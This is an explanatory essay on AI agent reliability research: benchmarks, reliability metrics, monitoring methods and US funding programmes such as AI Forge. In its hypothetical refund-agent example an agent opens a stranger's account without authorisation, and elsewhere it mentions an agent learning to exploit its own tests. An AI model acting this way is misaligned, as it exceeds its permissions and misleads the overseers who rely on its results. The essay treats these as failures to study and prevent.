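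When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. In November 2025, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon at only 27 minutes. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released the same month, had a much shorter 50% horizon (2 hours 42 minutes) but a slightly longer 80% horizon (32 minutes). By February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 14.5 hours, with a range of 6 to 98 hours because few of its tasks were long enough to challenge the model. Models released since then are stronger.

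In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, which is the constant failure rate of classical reliability engineering. If so, its 80% horizon would be about 32% of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, close to the measured 15. For Opus 4.5 it predicts 93 minutes, more than three times the measured 27. Opus 4.5 completed some very long tasks but still failed a fair number of short ones, a pattern that a constant failure rate can't describe.

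METR's range for each model is wide, so the difference between Opus 4.5 and the model it was compared with could be partly noise. METR found that the 50% and 80% horizons grew at about the same pace over the longer period from 2019 to early 2025. An 80% horizon also doesn't measure all-of-k success, because it averages over different tasks of the same length.

### Would more capable models be reliable anyway?

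Rabanser and colleagues argue that better models could make reliability research unnecessary only if they became perfectly accurate. A model that always succeeds is also consistent, and it can truthfully state 100% confidence every time. They add that current agents aren't perfectly accurate and may not be soon, because people keep giving them harder tasks. Two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can fail in quite different ways, as the refund agents Fixed and Random do.

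How reliable an agent must be depends on the job. If failures are random, an agent needs to succeed on 99.87% of individual attempts to complete 99% of tasks on all eight attempts. At that rate, a shop that handles 1,000 claims a day would make about one mistake a day. Many shops could accept that, and for them the objection would be correct in practice. They would still need evidence that the agent was that reliable, though. Even with a more capable model, showing that fewer than one claim in 1,000 goes wrong takes about 3,000 claims without a mistake.

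In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues tested the objection more directly by checking whether scores on safety benchmarks simply follow capability. They combined each model's results on several ordinary benchmarks into one capability score, then calculated how closely each safety benchmark tracked it across dozens of models. Many tracked it very closely. Scores on such benchmarks will probably improve without any safety research, and a laboratory can present general capability gains as safety progress. They recommended working on properties that don't improve automatically as models become more capable.

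The same check works on the Princeton scores. A correlation of 1 means that a score rises in a straight line with accuracy, and 0 means that there is no such relationship. The dashboard's figures for the 15 agents give:

| Score | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Overall reliability | 0.92 |
| Brier score | 0.93 |
| Calibration | 0.91 |
| Discrimination | 0.53 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.43 |
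| Robustness | 0.31 |

The overall score, then, mostly tracks accuracy, which supports the objection more than the study's headline would lead readers to expect. Reliability does lag behind accuracy, as in the headline, but the lag is not very large. The slopes of the two trend lines are hard to compare because reliability and accuracy have different scales. The shortfall in overall reliability falls by 58%, from 0.31 for the lowest-scoring agent to 0.13 for the highest, while the share of tasks that agents fail falls by 76% from the least accurate agent to the most accurate.

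The strong link comes mainly from the confidence scores. Ren and colleagues had already found that the Brier score closely follows capability, and Rabanser and colleagues use it as their overall measure of predictability. Even calibration can improve just because an agent becomes more accurate. An agent that always claims 90% confidence has a calibration score of about 0.40 when it is right 30% of the time and 0.90 when it is right 80% of the time. Some of the improvement in calibration may therefore come from higher accuracy rather than from agents judging their own confidence better.

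Discrimination, consistency and robustness have much weaker links with accuracy, although 15 agents are too few to estimate those links precisely. The most accurate agent, at 80%, had a discrimination score of only 0.54, tied for the lowest, so its confidence was almost useless for deciding which answers to check.

*EarthRecord* (2026) tests agents on satellite images covering four decades and asks each model 226 of its questions three times. The better models were generally more consistent. The six leading models gave a mixture of right and wrong conclusions on only 11 to 28 of these questions, while GPT-6 Luna, one of the weakest, did so on 100.

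But the leading models ranked differently on consistency than on accuracy. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was right in 87% of its runs and GPT-6.1 Sol in 84%, so a benchmark with one run per question would probably have favoured Sonnet. They were right all three times on almost the same number of questions, 183 for Sonnet and 184 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Sonnet had mixed results on 28 questions and was always wrong on 15, while GPT-6.1 Sol had mixed results on 11 and was always wrong on 31. The Princeton formula gives an outcome consistency of 0.89 for Sonnet and 0.96 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Sonnet is the better choice for a user who can recognise a wrong answer and try again, but a user who can find out in advance which kinds of question to avoid might prefer GPT-6.1 Sol.

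*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) found a similar difference that a single run would have missed. GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 engineering problems in each of three runs, while GPT-6 Sol solved only 16 in all three, although their first-run scores were too close to tell apart statistically. The objection predicts Astra's perfect record, but that record did not extend to the satellite questions in *EarthRecord*, where Astra had mixed results on 18.

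The objection therefore holds for much of what researchers have been measuring. If a funder pays for better Brier scores on a fixed benchmark, the next generation of models may achieve the same scores without that funding. The objection is much weaker for an agent's ability to identify its own failures and for its consistency on tasks near the limit of what it can do. It doesn't apply to measuring how often a particular system fails.

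### Methods from the factory and the field

A benchmark can show that an agent fails, but an engineer also needs to know why, how to notice it in use and whether a repair worked. Pan and colleagues adapted established reliability methods for this. They begin with failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways a system can fail before it does, along with the likely causes, the signs that would reveal each failure and the controls that would limit it. For AI systems they look for failures at four levels, which the refund agent can illustrate:

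- At the component level, the model misreads the amount on a receipt, or the software that fetches the shop's policy returns an old version.
- In the operational loop, the payment tool times out and the agent tries again without checking, so the customer receives the money twice.
- In the agent's conduct, it opens a stranger's account to settle a claim, which nobody authorised.
- In the network and its governance, a second agent that should check refunds approves the same mistakes, and nobody is responsible for noticing.

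One incident can involve several levels, and each level needs a different fix. A better model might misread fewer receipts. Preventing the double payment requires a rule that the agent must check whether the first payment went through. For the stranger's account, Pan and colleagues want a separate program, which the agent can't switch off, to check each action against the agent's permissions. They suggest describing the agent's job as carefully as a junior employee's, while giving it no more access than untrusted software.

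The problem that Knight and Leveson found in 1986 recurs at the fourth level. Suppose the refund agent makes a mistake on 1% of claims and the checking agent misses 1% of mistakes. If those events were independent, one claim in 10,000 would go wrong. But Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together. If the checking agent has the same weaknesses as the refund agent and misses half of its mistakes, one claim in 200 goes wrong, 50 times as many. Information can also get lost when agents are added, because each one passes on a summary of what it received.

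Once a system is in use, its failure rate can change without warning when a supplier updates the model or a company edits its policy. Pan and colleagues recommend sequential monitoring, which updates the evidence after every event instead of waiting for a monthly report. A common version, CUSUM, keeps a running total. Suppose the refund agent normally fails on 1% of claims and the shop wants to know quickly if that rises to 3%. Each failure adds $\ln(0.03/0.01)$, or about 1.10, to the total. Each success subtracts about 0.02, and the total never goes below zero. If the alarm sounds when the total reaches 4, four failures close together will set it off.

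At that threshold, the shop would typically discover the change after a few hundred claims and would have a false alarm once every several thousand claims. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but delays the discovery. The shop also has to find out which refunds were wrong. Customers are unlikely to report that they received too much, so the monitoring works only as well as the shop's own checks on individual claims.

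Engineers compare the failure rate before and after a repair. Pan and colleagues count retraining a model, changing its instructions and narrowing its permissions as repairs. They would treat an agent's changes to itself the same way. They would record each change as a new version and test it independently, because a higher score might only mean that the agent had learned to exploit the test.

Comparing failure rates requires a measure of use, such as miles driven, which reliability engineers call exposure. If reports of agents issuing bad refunds double in a year, the agents may have become worse, or shops may be using twice as many of them. Pan and colleagues therefore consider collections of AI incidents useful only for finding similar cases and listing causes.

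Whether an agent appears less reliable after an update can depend on the choice of exposure. Suppose an agent makes two mistakes per 1,000 claims and needs ten tool calls for each claim. If an update reduces the calls to five but the mistakes stay the same, the failure rate per claim doesn't change, but the rate per tool call doubles. The shop cares about claims, but an engineer looking for faulty tools may care about calls, so a useful log has to record both.

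Failures also tend to come in bunches, which makes trends look more certain than they are. A simple statistical model assumes that the variance of monthly counts is about equal to their average. In the Californian self-driving data, Waymo's counts had about twice that variance. Pan and colleagues therefore multiplied the uncertainty in Waymo's trend by the square root of 2.03, raising it from 0.011 to 0.016. After this correction, Waymo's apparent improvement could no longer be distinguished from no change. Pony AI, which had only 43 disengagements, still showed an improvement of about 14% a month after a larger correction. AI agents' failures will probably bunch even more, because one bad update can affect every customer on the same day.

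The paper's three case studies cover self-driving cars, an image classifier under attack, and simulated errors in a vehicle's perception software. None involves a language-model agent. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their recommended controls for agents are sound engineering practice, but that nobody has yet measured how they affect failures in real-world use.

### NIST's draft method

In 2026, NIST published a draft method for designing such tests, the TEVV-Athlon framework (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). Pan and colleagues summarise the method in four stages: stating the objectives, building an evaluation suited to the context, applying the measurements, and questioning the resulting evidence.

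For the refund agent, the objective might be to pay fewer than one wrong refund per 1,000 valid claims. Building the evaluation would mean collecting claims that resemble the shop's real ones, including some with badly typed messages or missing receipts. Measurement would mean running the agent several times on each claim and recording its steps and the final payment. Questioning the evidence would include checking whether the answer key was right and whether the agent could have seen it. Both problems affected the benchmarks in the Princeton study, and some instances went unnoticed until outside researchers found them.

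Many agent benchmarks have been weakest at the last stage. A precise score can still fail to measure what it was meant to if the test claims are too easy or the judge makes mistakes. The first stage matters just as much, because a team that starts from an existing benchmark will usually measure whatever that benchmark measures. In comments on a NIST draft, the Princeton University researchers argued that existing benchmarks almost always measure capability, and offered their metrics as a way to measure reliability, which NIST's risk framework treats as a foundation.

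## 2025: The case for public funding and the ranking of research problems

In 2025, while the White House was preparing its AI Action Plan and a new edition of the national AI research plan, several American groups argued that the federal government should pay for more measurements like these. Others tried to work out which research problems most deserved funding.

### Why a government might pay

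Research results are hard to keep private. If one company works out how to predict when agents fail, its rivals can read the paper or hire the researchers, so the company that paid gets only part of the benefit. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies this standard argument to AI safety research, adds that such research has high upfront costs, and calls public grants essential. As an alternative, it suggests that the law could require AI companies to insure themselves through a body they owned jointly, which would have a reason to fund research that prevents claims.

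Failures can also hurt people who never chose the product. If the refund agent sends a customer's bank details to a stranger, the customer may lose their savings and the shop only a sale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats this as a market failure, and finds that the incentive to invest in safety is weakest where harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Many applications also depend on the same few models, so one fault can affect all of them at once.

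Some buyers appear only after the research is done. For example, nobody can sell an aircraft controlled by a neural network until somebody has produced evidence of safety that regulators accept. Defence has a similar problem, since few commercial customers will pay for protection against a foreign intelligence service.

The last argument is that outside researchers lack access to leading models. Training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so outsiders can't repeat the work to check it, and companies keep their most capable systems for internal use. This is a good reason to help outside researchers, but money alone won't help them if a company refuses to give them access.

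### The Federation's proposal

Kraprayoon made the fullest proposal in a memo that the Federation of American Scientists published in June 2025. He wanted research on three problems: understanding behaviour that emerges as models grow, securing AI hardware and infrastructure, and measuring and securing agents. Much of this is reliability research only in the broad sense. The plan had three parts:

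- The White House science office and the National Science Foundation (NSF) would name these problems as priorities and publish a yearly survey of progress.
- DARPA and NSF would jointly lead a consortium of agencies, companies and universities, using contracts that are more flexible than ordinary federal ones.
- NSF would run a fellowship costing about $40 million a year, including grants. Some fellows would do research as doctoral students or postdocs. Others would serve fixed terms handing out small, fast grants.

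Kraprayoon thought agencies could start without new laws or new money by moving 5% to 10% of their existing AI research funds and running the fellowship as a $5–10 million pilot. NSF has nearly $800 million a year for AI research, so it would move $40–80 million. It probably already spends about $48 million on robustness and safety, so if all the moved money went there, that spending could roughly double or more than double.

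The sums are small compared with those in some rival proposals. The New Lines Institute's *making machine learning safe for the world* calls for $1.5 billion over five years for a single approach, neuro-symbolic AI, which combines learning with explicit rules. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* proposes, among other measures, that agencies favour interpretable systems when buying AI for high-stakes work, although according to the memo nobody yet has a good way to rank systems by interpretability.

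### Would customers pay anyway?

Kraprayoon limits his case for public funding to problems with a distant or uncertain reward, such as failures that arise when many companies' agents interact and nobody knows who is liable. He accepts that suppliers already have a reason to fix common failures, because a shop whose agent pays wrong refunds loses money and will look for a better agent.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, examined these incentives with a mathematical model. One supplier provides a language model to several competing firms, which bear the costs of its mistakes. The supplier first decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each firm over the price. Each firm can add training of its own before it competes for customers. A firm's cost per unit of output is

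$$c = a + \frac{b}{N^{\beta}}, \qquad N = k + (n+1)^{\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples the supplier collects and $k$ is the number the firm collects. The cost with perfect training is $a$, while $b$ and $\beta$ determine how much mistakes cost and how quickly training reduces them. The exponent $\rho$ discounts the supplier's examples because they are less relevant to the firm's work. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the supplier's 10,000 examples are worth about 100 of the firm's own, but every firm benefits from them.

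In this model, competing firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The supplier may spend too little, because it pays for the training before the bargaining starts and the firms keep part of the savings. Suppose $1 million of training would save the firms $2 million. If the supplier can recover only 40% of those savings through higher prices, it gets $800,000, which is less than the training costs, so it has no reason to do the training.

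The objection is therefore stronger for the shop than for the company that supplies its AI model. But in Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard also raises investment, so the result doesn't favour research grants over regulation. The model leaves out catastrophic risks, where the case for public money may be strongest.

Published papers give some evidence of what companies study. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five leading companies and six American universities. Using an OpenAI model, they classified 1,178 as safety and reliability research, about 15% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. The companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release. Only 4% of corporate papers dealt with high-stakes problems that arise when models are in use, such as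 medical advice, misinformation and hallucination.

But the figure for universities was only 6%. More money for universities would do little to close that gap unless the grants specified the topic. Counting papers also misses research that companies do not publish.

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney and Guest, 2024) covered 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and identified interactions between AI systems as one of the neglected topics. This supports Kraprayoon's interest in agents, but the study came from his own institute, so it isn't independent support.

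A harder objection is that companies often don't use the methods they already have. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and better methods won't be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. Enforcing rules would probably have done more to prevent those incidents than funding more research.

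### Who has the models and the people?

*Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that industry was producing 90% of notable AI models by 2024. It also reports that the US government allocated $1.5 billion to non-defence academic AI research, as much as Google spent on DeepMind alone. A $40 million fellowship is too small to change the balance between industry and academia.

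Kraprayoon proposes that companies in the consortium provide models and computing credits. In return, government-funded researchers would work on the companies' problems, and the companies would get early access to the results and full commercial rights to them. The government could use the results for its own purposes.

Companies might well accept those terms, but the terms weaken the public-good argument. Publication rules would matter as much as the budget, because if members get the results first and control their commercial use, a small rival outside the consortium may get little from research its taxes paid for.

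How much access researchers need depends on the question. Rabanser and colleagues needed only companies' commercial interfaces, and got computing credits from OpenAI and Google. Studying a model's internal mechanisms requires its weights, which researchers can download for open-weight models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that these models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. Findings about an open model may not hold for a closed one, but researchers can develop many methods on open models first.

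Failure data from real use is harder to get. Strauss and colleagues point out that only companies hold the logs of how people use their models and the reports of failures. A company may withhold internal access even from outside researchers it funds. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026) reported that OpenAI's fellows would receive a stipend, mentoring and credits for its public interface, but no access to its internal systems. The lack of data from real use may be the most serious gap for reliability research, since researchers need it to measure how often models fail in practice. Grants could pay for a shared reporting system, but governments would probably have to require companies to contribute to it.

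### Research that goes out of date

A four-year grant can outlast several generations of models. New models overtook both TrojAI's detection methods and ARIA's cancelled competition.

Other results have lasted for decades. The arithmetic of failure-free testing is the same for an AI agent as for a radio, and Knight and Leveson's finding about shared mistakes applies to any pair of AI agents. Research on how to measure failures tends to stay useful longer than a defence built for one kind of model. *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, the grant programme page of the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, names resistance to obsolescence as a goal.

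Kraprayoon also proposes speeding up funding by making more use of NSF's existing fast grants. He cites an earlier scheme in which more than 10% of projects led to "transformative" results, but his memo gives no comparable figure for ordinary grants, so it isn't clear that speed helped.

### Faster deployment

Reliability research may also lead people to use AI more, or in riskier settings. Wider use is the goal for many advocates of funding. Kraprayoon's memo treats low trust as an obstacle to adoption and cites a poll in which only 32% of Americans trusted AI.

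Wider use can lead to more failures even when each task becomes safer. Suppose the refund agent handles 1,000 claims a day and gets one in 100 wrong, which makes ten mistakes. Research reduces the error rate to one in 500, and the shop then gives the agent all 10,000 of its daily claims. The agent now makes 20 mistakes a day. Whether customers are worse off depends on how often the people it replaced made mistakes. The shop's total falls from 55 mistakes a day to 20 if they got one claim in 200 wrong, but rises from about 15 to 20 if they got one in 2,000 wrong.

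Rabanser and colleagues warn that companies could use good reliability scores to justify premature deployment, and they advise treating a good score as necessary but not sufficient for deployment. This advice is sensible, but nothing obliges companies to follow it.

Safety research can also make models more capable. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled a laboratory that divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. In a scenario that starts with a 75% chance of catastrophe, taking computing power from customers and using it early for safety research reduces the chance to 51%, without delaying any new capability. These numbers follow from assumed risks and are not forecasts. In the model, fixing safety research's share in advance has little downside unless that research also advances capability, and Gan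 notes that the two kinds of research are hard to tell apart.

A funder can reduce this problem by choosing projects carefully. A better test of how often agents fail helps companies somewhat in building stronger agents, but it also gives buyers a reason to refuse unreliable ones. A training method that makes agents succeed more often is much closer to ordinary product development.

### Fifty-three experts and 105 problems

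To find out which problems matter most, O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of "AI reliability and security" research. Fifty-three rated at least one area between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents picked the broad categories they knew and could skip anything unfamiliar.

They rated each area from 1 to 5 on two statements. For importance, the statement was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. For tractability, it was that an extra $10 million over two years would produce significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score with a maximum of 25. They ranked only the 76 areas with at least three ratings on both questions. These are the top five, the bottom one and some areas close to reliability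 engineering:

| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | People rating importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3 |
| 2 | Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| 3 | Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
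| 4 | Overseeing and monitoring agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
| 5 | Testing cyberattack abilities | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 4 |
| 14 | Evaluation methods and metrics | 4.14 | 4.20 | 17.40 | 14 |
| 35 | Measuring uncertainty | 3.75 | 3.75 | 14.06 | 4 |
| 54 | Formal verification | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11.80 | 11 |
| 65 | Robustness to adversarial changes | 3.25 | 3.00 | 9.75 | 4 |
| 76 | How training error varies with a network's weights | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 | 3 |

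Practical testing and monitoring scored well, while the theory of deep learning came last. Some security work scored high on importance but low on tractability. Controlling access to models' weights, for example, scored 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that governments are well placed to fund such areas because the research probably needs larger programmes over more years.

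The exact order means very little. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all gave it a 5. If one had given it a 4, it would have dropped to third, and a 3 would have put it sixth. The ratings for evaluation methods and for the detection of hidden abilities, which came sixth, are more reliable because 14 to 16 people rated each and largely agreed. The published list of the 15 most promising areas also contains an error. Every area on it was supposed to average at least 4 for both importance and tractability, but two averaged 3.86 and 3.50 for tractability.

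O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small and uneven, that respondents may have favoured their own fields, that the definitions put long or expensive projects at a disadvantage, and that new kinds of reasoning model appeared during the survey. They still call it a strong signal that 52 of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable. I think it's a weak signal, because most researchers would say that about the field they chose to work in.

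The definition of importance matters most for reliability because it puts research on everyday failures at a disadvantage. An agent that gets one refund in 100 wrong will probably never cause 100 deaths. Twenty-nine areas, including all those on robots and on computer vision under attack, went unranked for lack of ratings, so their absence doesn't mean that experts thought them unimportant.

### The National Academies' agenda

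The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study by an expert committee, is mainly about robots and vehicles. It covers physical systems such as cars, medical robots and power grids, but not chatbots.

The committee starts by comparing image classifiers with safety standards. The best classifier it cites is right 97.0% of the time on ImageNet, so its error rate is 30 million times the one in a billion commonly required of safety-critical systems. Improving the classifier won't close that gap, so engineers have to build a system that stays safe when the classifier is wrong, for example by adding radar or making the classifier flag uncertain predictions. If a car relied on such safeguards alone to meet the requirement, they would have to catch all but one in 30 million of the classifier's mistakes.

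The National Academies list ten research gaps without ranking them or giving budgets. Three concern data, benchmarks and learning algorithms for safety-critical work. Two concern how to stop a model from relying on misleading shortcuts it has learned, and how to trace its answers to their causes. Two concern expressing and calibrating uncertainty about complicated predictions, such as the path a cyclist will take. The other three are verification, evaluation of whole systems, and task-specific measurements.

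The proposed benchmarks differ from ordinary ones. Each would divide a task into scenarios, state how much harm a failure would do in each, and require the total risk to stay below a limit even if the mix of scenarios changed. Suppose a car's detector fails on one trip in 10,000 in clear weather, causing 1 unit of harm, and on one trip in 100 in fog, causing 10 units. If 1% of trips are foggy, the expected harm per trip is

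$$0.99 \times 0.0001 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 0.01 \times 10 \approx 0.0011$$

If 20% are foggy, it is about 0.020, or 18 times as much, although the detector hasn't changed. A detector that passes in Arizona could therefore fail in San Francisco, and an average score from either place wouldn't show why.

The committee found that the largest gap was in evaluating complete systems in the settings where people use them. Researchers have mostly tested whether isolated models perform well under expected conditions. They have only recently begun to study small departures from those conditions, and have largely ignored how systems recover from unexpected events. The committee also judged that existing verification methods can't scale up enough to give meaningful guarantees for large language models.

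### Linking methods to results

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank in Washington, gave the government different advice. In its *Comments to OSTP and NITRD*, ITIF criticized the national research plan for concentrating on preventing harm and wanted it to promote useful AI instead. ITIF argued that making a system safer doesn't guarantee that anyone will adopt it.

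Its most useful suggestion concerns a tool that looks up documents before giving diabetic veterans health information. Researchers can offer the Department of Veterans Affairs many techniques for making the tool reliable, such as finding better documents, ranking them differently, filtering out false statements or flagging uncertain answers. But there is little research on which of these matters most in practice.

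That question is easy to turn into an experiment. Four techniques, each switched on or off, give 16 versions of the tool. If one technique reduces wrong answers from 5% to 4%, researchers need about 6,700 answers with it and 6,700 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each technique is used in half of the versions, so about 840 answers from each version would be enough to test all four, if the techniques don't strongly affect one another. Somebody with medical knowledge would have to check more than 13,000 answers. A single hospital would be unlikely to pay for that, but many hospitals could use the result.

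The survey, the National Academies and ITIF all call for better ways to measure how AI systems behave, and the Academies and ITIF want those measurements tied to a particular use. They disagree about which failures matter. The survey's definition gives more weight to catastrophes, the Academies study physical harm, and ITIF worries mainly that useful systems won't be adopted. So verification is one of the Academies' ten gaps but came 54th in the survey, and uncertainty accounts for two of the gaps but came 35th. ITIF and the Academies also want research on producing better data, which is rare among the survey's top-ranked problems.

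For reliability as engineers use the term, the Academies' list is the best guide to what researchers don't know, and ITIF's question would be the clearest topic for a grant. The survey is more useful to a funder worried about catastrophic misuse or loss of control.

### Who else pays

Schmidt Sciences, Coefficient Giving and several Princeton programmes funded the Princeton study of agent reliability. Schmidt Sciences also lists a project called "Five Nines of Reliability for AI Agents". Five nines usually means 99.999% success, or one failure in 100,000 tasks, and demonstrating it would take about 300,000 tasks without a failure. Coefficient Giving also funded the National Academies study and, as O'Brien and colleagues note, gave $25 million for benchmarks that test agents on realistic tasks.

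Donors paid for the Princeton study, and the AI companies contributed only computing credits. This weakens the claim that only governments will fund such research, but it supports the narrower claim that ordinary customers won't. Schmidt Sciences calls this research a "global public good" and says that commercial incentives for it are often weak.

Relying on a few donors has its own risks. Coefficient Giving paid for a large part of the evidence, helped fund NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme and now invites founders to start new organisations through its *Project Tailwind*. If its priorities are wrong, much of the field's may be too. Its money is also tied to the industry under study. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that the next wave of funding depends on two stock-market listings. A fall in AI shares could therefore shrink the budget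 for checking AI systems just when companies are under the most pressure to cut costs.

Governments can also pool their money with companies'. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the £27 million in Britain's Alignment Project, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Republic World's *OpenAI, Microsoft Join UK-led Global Coalition To Safeguard AI Development* (2026) also names Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences among the backers. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reported OpenAI's statement that its contribution would not influence which projects the government's institute chose. OpenAI also said that outside teams could pursue ideas that might not fit any one company's plans. The arrangement gives researchers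 some independence from any single backer, as long as the project could survive without OpenAI's fifth of the money.

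## 2025 to 2026: Reliability research in American plans, programmes and budgets

The White House published America's AI Action Plan in July 2025. The plan is mostly about removing regulations, building data centres and exporting American technology, but in one short passage it argues for reliability research in the broad sense. It says that a model nobody can explain is hard to predict, and therefore hard to use where lives are at stake, so research on interpretability, control and robustness would let the government use AI more fully in national security.

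Engineers with a long test record can predict how often an AI system will fail without being able to explain its behaviour, as long as conditions stay the same. An insurer can likewise predict how many of its customers will crash without understanding any of them. Conditions in war rarely repeat, so the argument for explanation is stronger for the military than for most other users.

America's AI Action Plan recommended that DARPA lead a programme on the three subjects with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the US AI Safety Institute. It also called for a new national AI research plan to prioritise these subjects, and for a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for weaknesses.

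### The Action Plan after a year

The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, compared the plan's 103 recommendations with the public record as of 27 August 2026. Its report, *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), lists seven as completed, 54 as partly implemented and nine as in progress. The center could not verify any progress on the other 33 from public sources.

"Completed" is a fairly weak standard here, because it means an agency has published an administrative product, such as a set of guidelines. Most of the evidence consists of announcements, requests for information and calls for proposals, so a research programme can count as progress before anyone has done any research. The Wilson Center found much less evidence of results, and wants next year's review to look for them.

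Model evaluation had moved further than most of the plan. NIST's Center had published evaluations of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. It had also published a preliminary study, conducted with Britain's AI Security Institute, of what a third Chinese model, Kimi K3, could do in a cyberattack. That study measures capability and risk of misuse, so a buyer would learn little from it about how often Kimi K3 fails at ordinary work. The auditors also found no public record of how agencies use the Center's findings when they buy AI systems.

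The new national research plan had apparently not appeared by the summer of 2026, which would leave the 2023 edition as the latest. The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), a yearly report to Congress on federal computing research, cites the Action Plan as the guide to AI spending and mentions no newer research plan. The White House's research priorities of July 2026 don't mention one either.

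### How AI Forge works

DARPA and NSF launched the DARPA-led programme, AI Forge, on 1 June 2026, a little over ten months after the Action Plan. Matthew Marge, who manages it at DARPA, argued that AI companies have the models and computing power, universities have the basic research, and neither can easily do work that needs both.

The agencies chose the problems with the help of a workshop in January 2026. Eight leading AI companies attended, as did other officials and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. They agreed on 15 research challenges, which DARPA plans to update every six months. DARPA's list of participants includes no universities, so the makers and buyers of AI systems set the questions for researchers. Their involvement probably made the problems more realistic, but it also gave companies a say in which of their products' weaknesses get attention.

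The 15 challenges are divided equally among interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. The control research aims to give people the technical means to specify goals, prevent unintended behaviour, correct a system quickly and keep oversight effective as AI becomes more capable. Only about a third of the challenges fit the engineers' narrow usage of "reliability". According to NSF, its own Erwin Gianchandani said at the launch that AI Forge would advance AI capabilities for national security, so at least one sponsor also expects it to make systems more powerful.

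DARPA first asked universities what they could offer. The request, *AI Forge Program* (2026), described projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, lasting up to a year, with several awards expected each year. DARPA received nearly 130 responses.

A nonprofit, Riverside Research, runs the forum through which universities apply. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a page on the forum's website, describes the procedure:

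1. Riverside publishes a call for proposals, and each university may answer with one abstract of up to five pages on one challenge.
2. A governing council picks some of the teams to present their ideas at a "Pitch Day".
3. The council chooses the winners, and Riverside negotiates a contract with each university.
4. The teams work for 12 months and then demonstrate their results to the council.

The limit of one abstract per university spreads opportunities widely, but it also means that Carnegie Mellon, with its many AI research groups, could submit only one, the same as a small college.

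The first round capped each project at $1.5 million, including overheads but not computing, which teams estimate separately. Teams use models through the cloud. This solves part of the access problem for university researchers, though probably not for a team that needs to examine a closed model's internal numbers.

The programme's licensing terms serve the public better than Kraprayoon's proposal, which favoured his consortium's member companies. AI Forge teams should release their work under a permissive open-source licence, so small companies outside the forum can use it too.

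AI Forge's total budget appears to be modest. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, a reprint of an announcement by the US Department of War (formerly Defense), lists $40 million for AI Forge without specifying a period. At $1.5 million per project, that would pay for at most 26 projects, before any administrative costs. In the same announcement, the department promised $200 million for laboratories that researchers can operate remotely.

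### Finding the cause of a late failure

One of the 15 challenges concerns failures that emerge only after a long series of steps. Suppose the refund agent handles a complaint in 200 steps. At step 12 it wrongly records that the customer has returned the goods, and at step 200 it pays the refund. To an inspector who checks only the last few steps, the payment will look sensible because it fits the agent's notes. DARPA wants methods that trace such a failure to its origin without access to the model's internals, and that produce evidence other people can test.

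One existing method is to change something and run the agent again. If engineers saved the agent's state after every step, they can restart it twenty times from step 100 and count how often it makes the wrong payment. If it nearly always does, the cause came earlier, so they try step 50 next. Each restart point halves the number of steps left to search, so eight points, or 160 runs, are enough to search 200 steps.

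This works only if one step caused most of the increase in the chance of failure. If the chance rises gradually, no restart point stands out. Engineers need about 700 runs from each of two points to tell a failure rate of 10% from one of 15%. Some failures also have two causes, such as a wrong note and a fraud filter that was offline. Removing either would have prevented the payment, so the experiment can't settle whether to blame the company that supplied the agent or the one that maintained the filter. Engineers also can't restore a real customer's situation, let alone a battlefield, to what it was at step 100.

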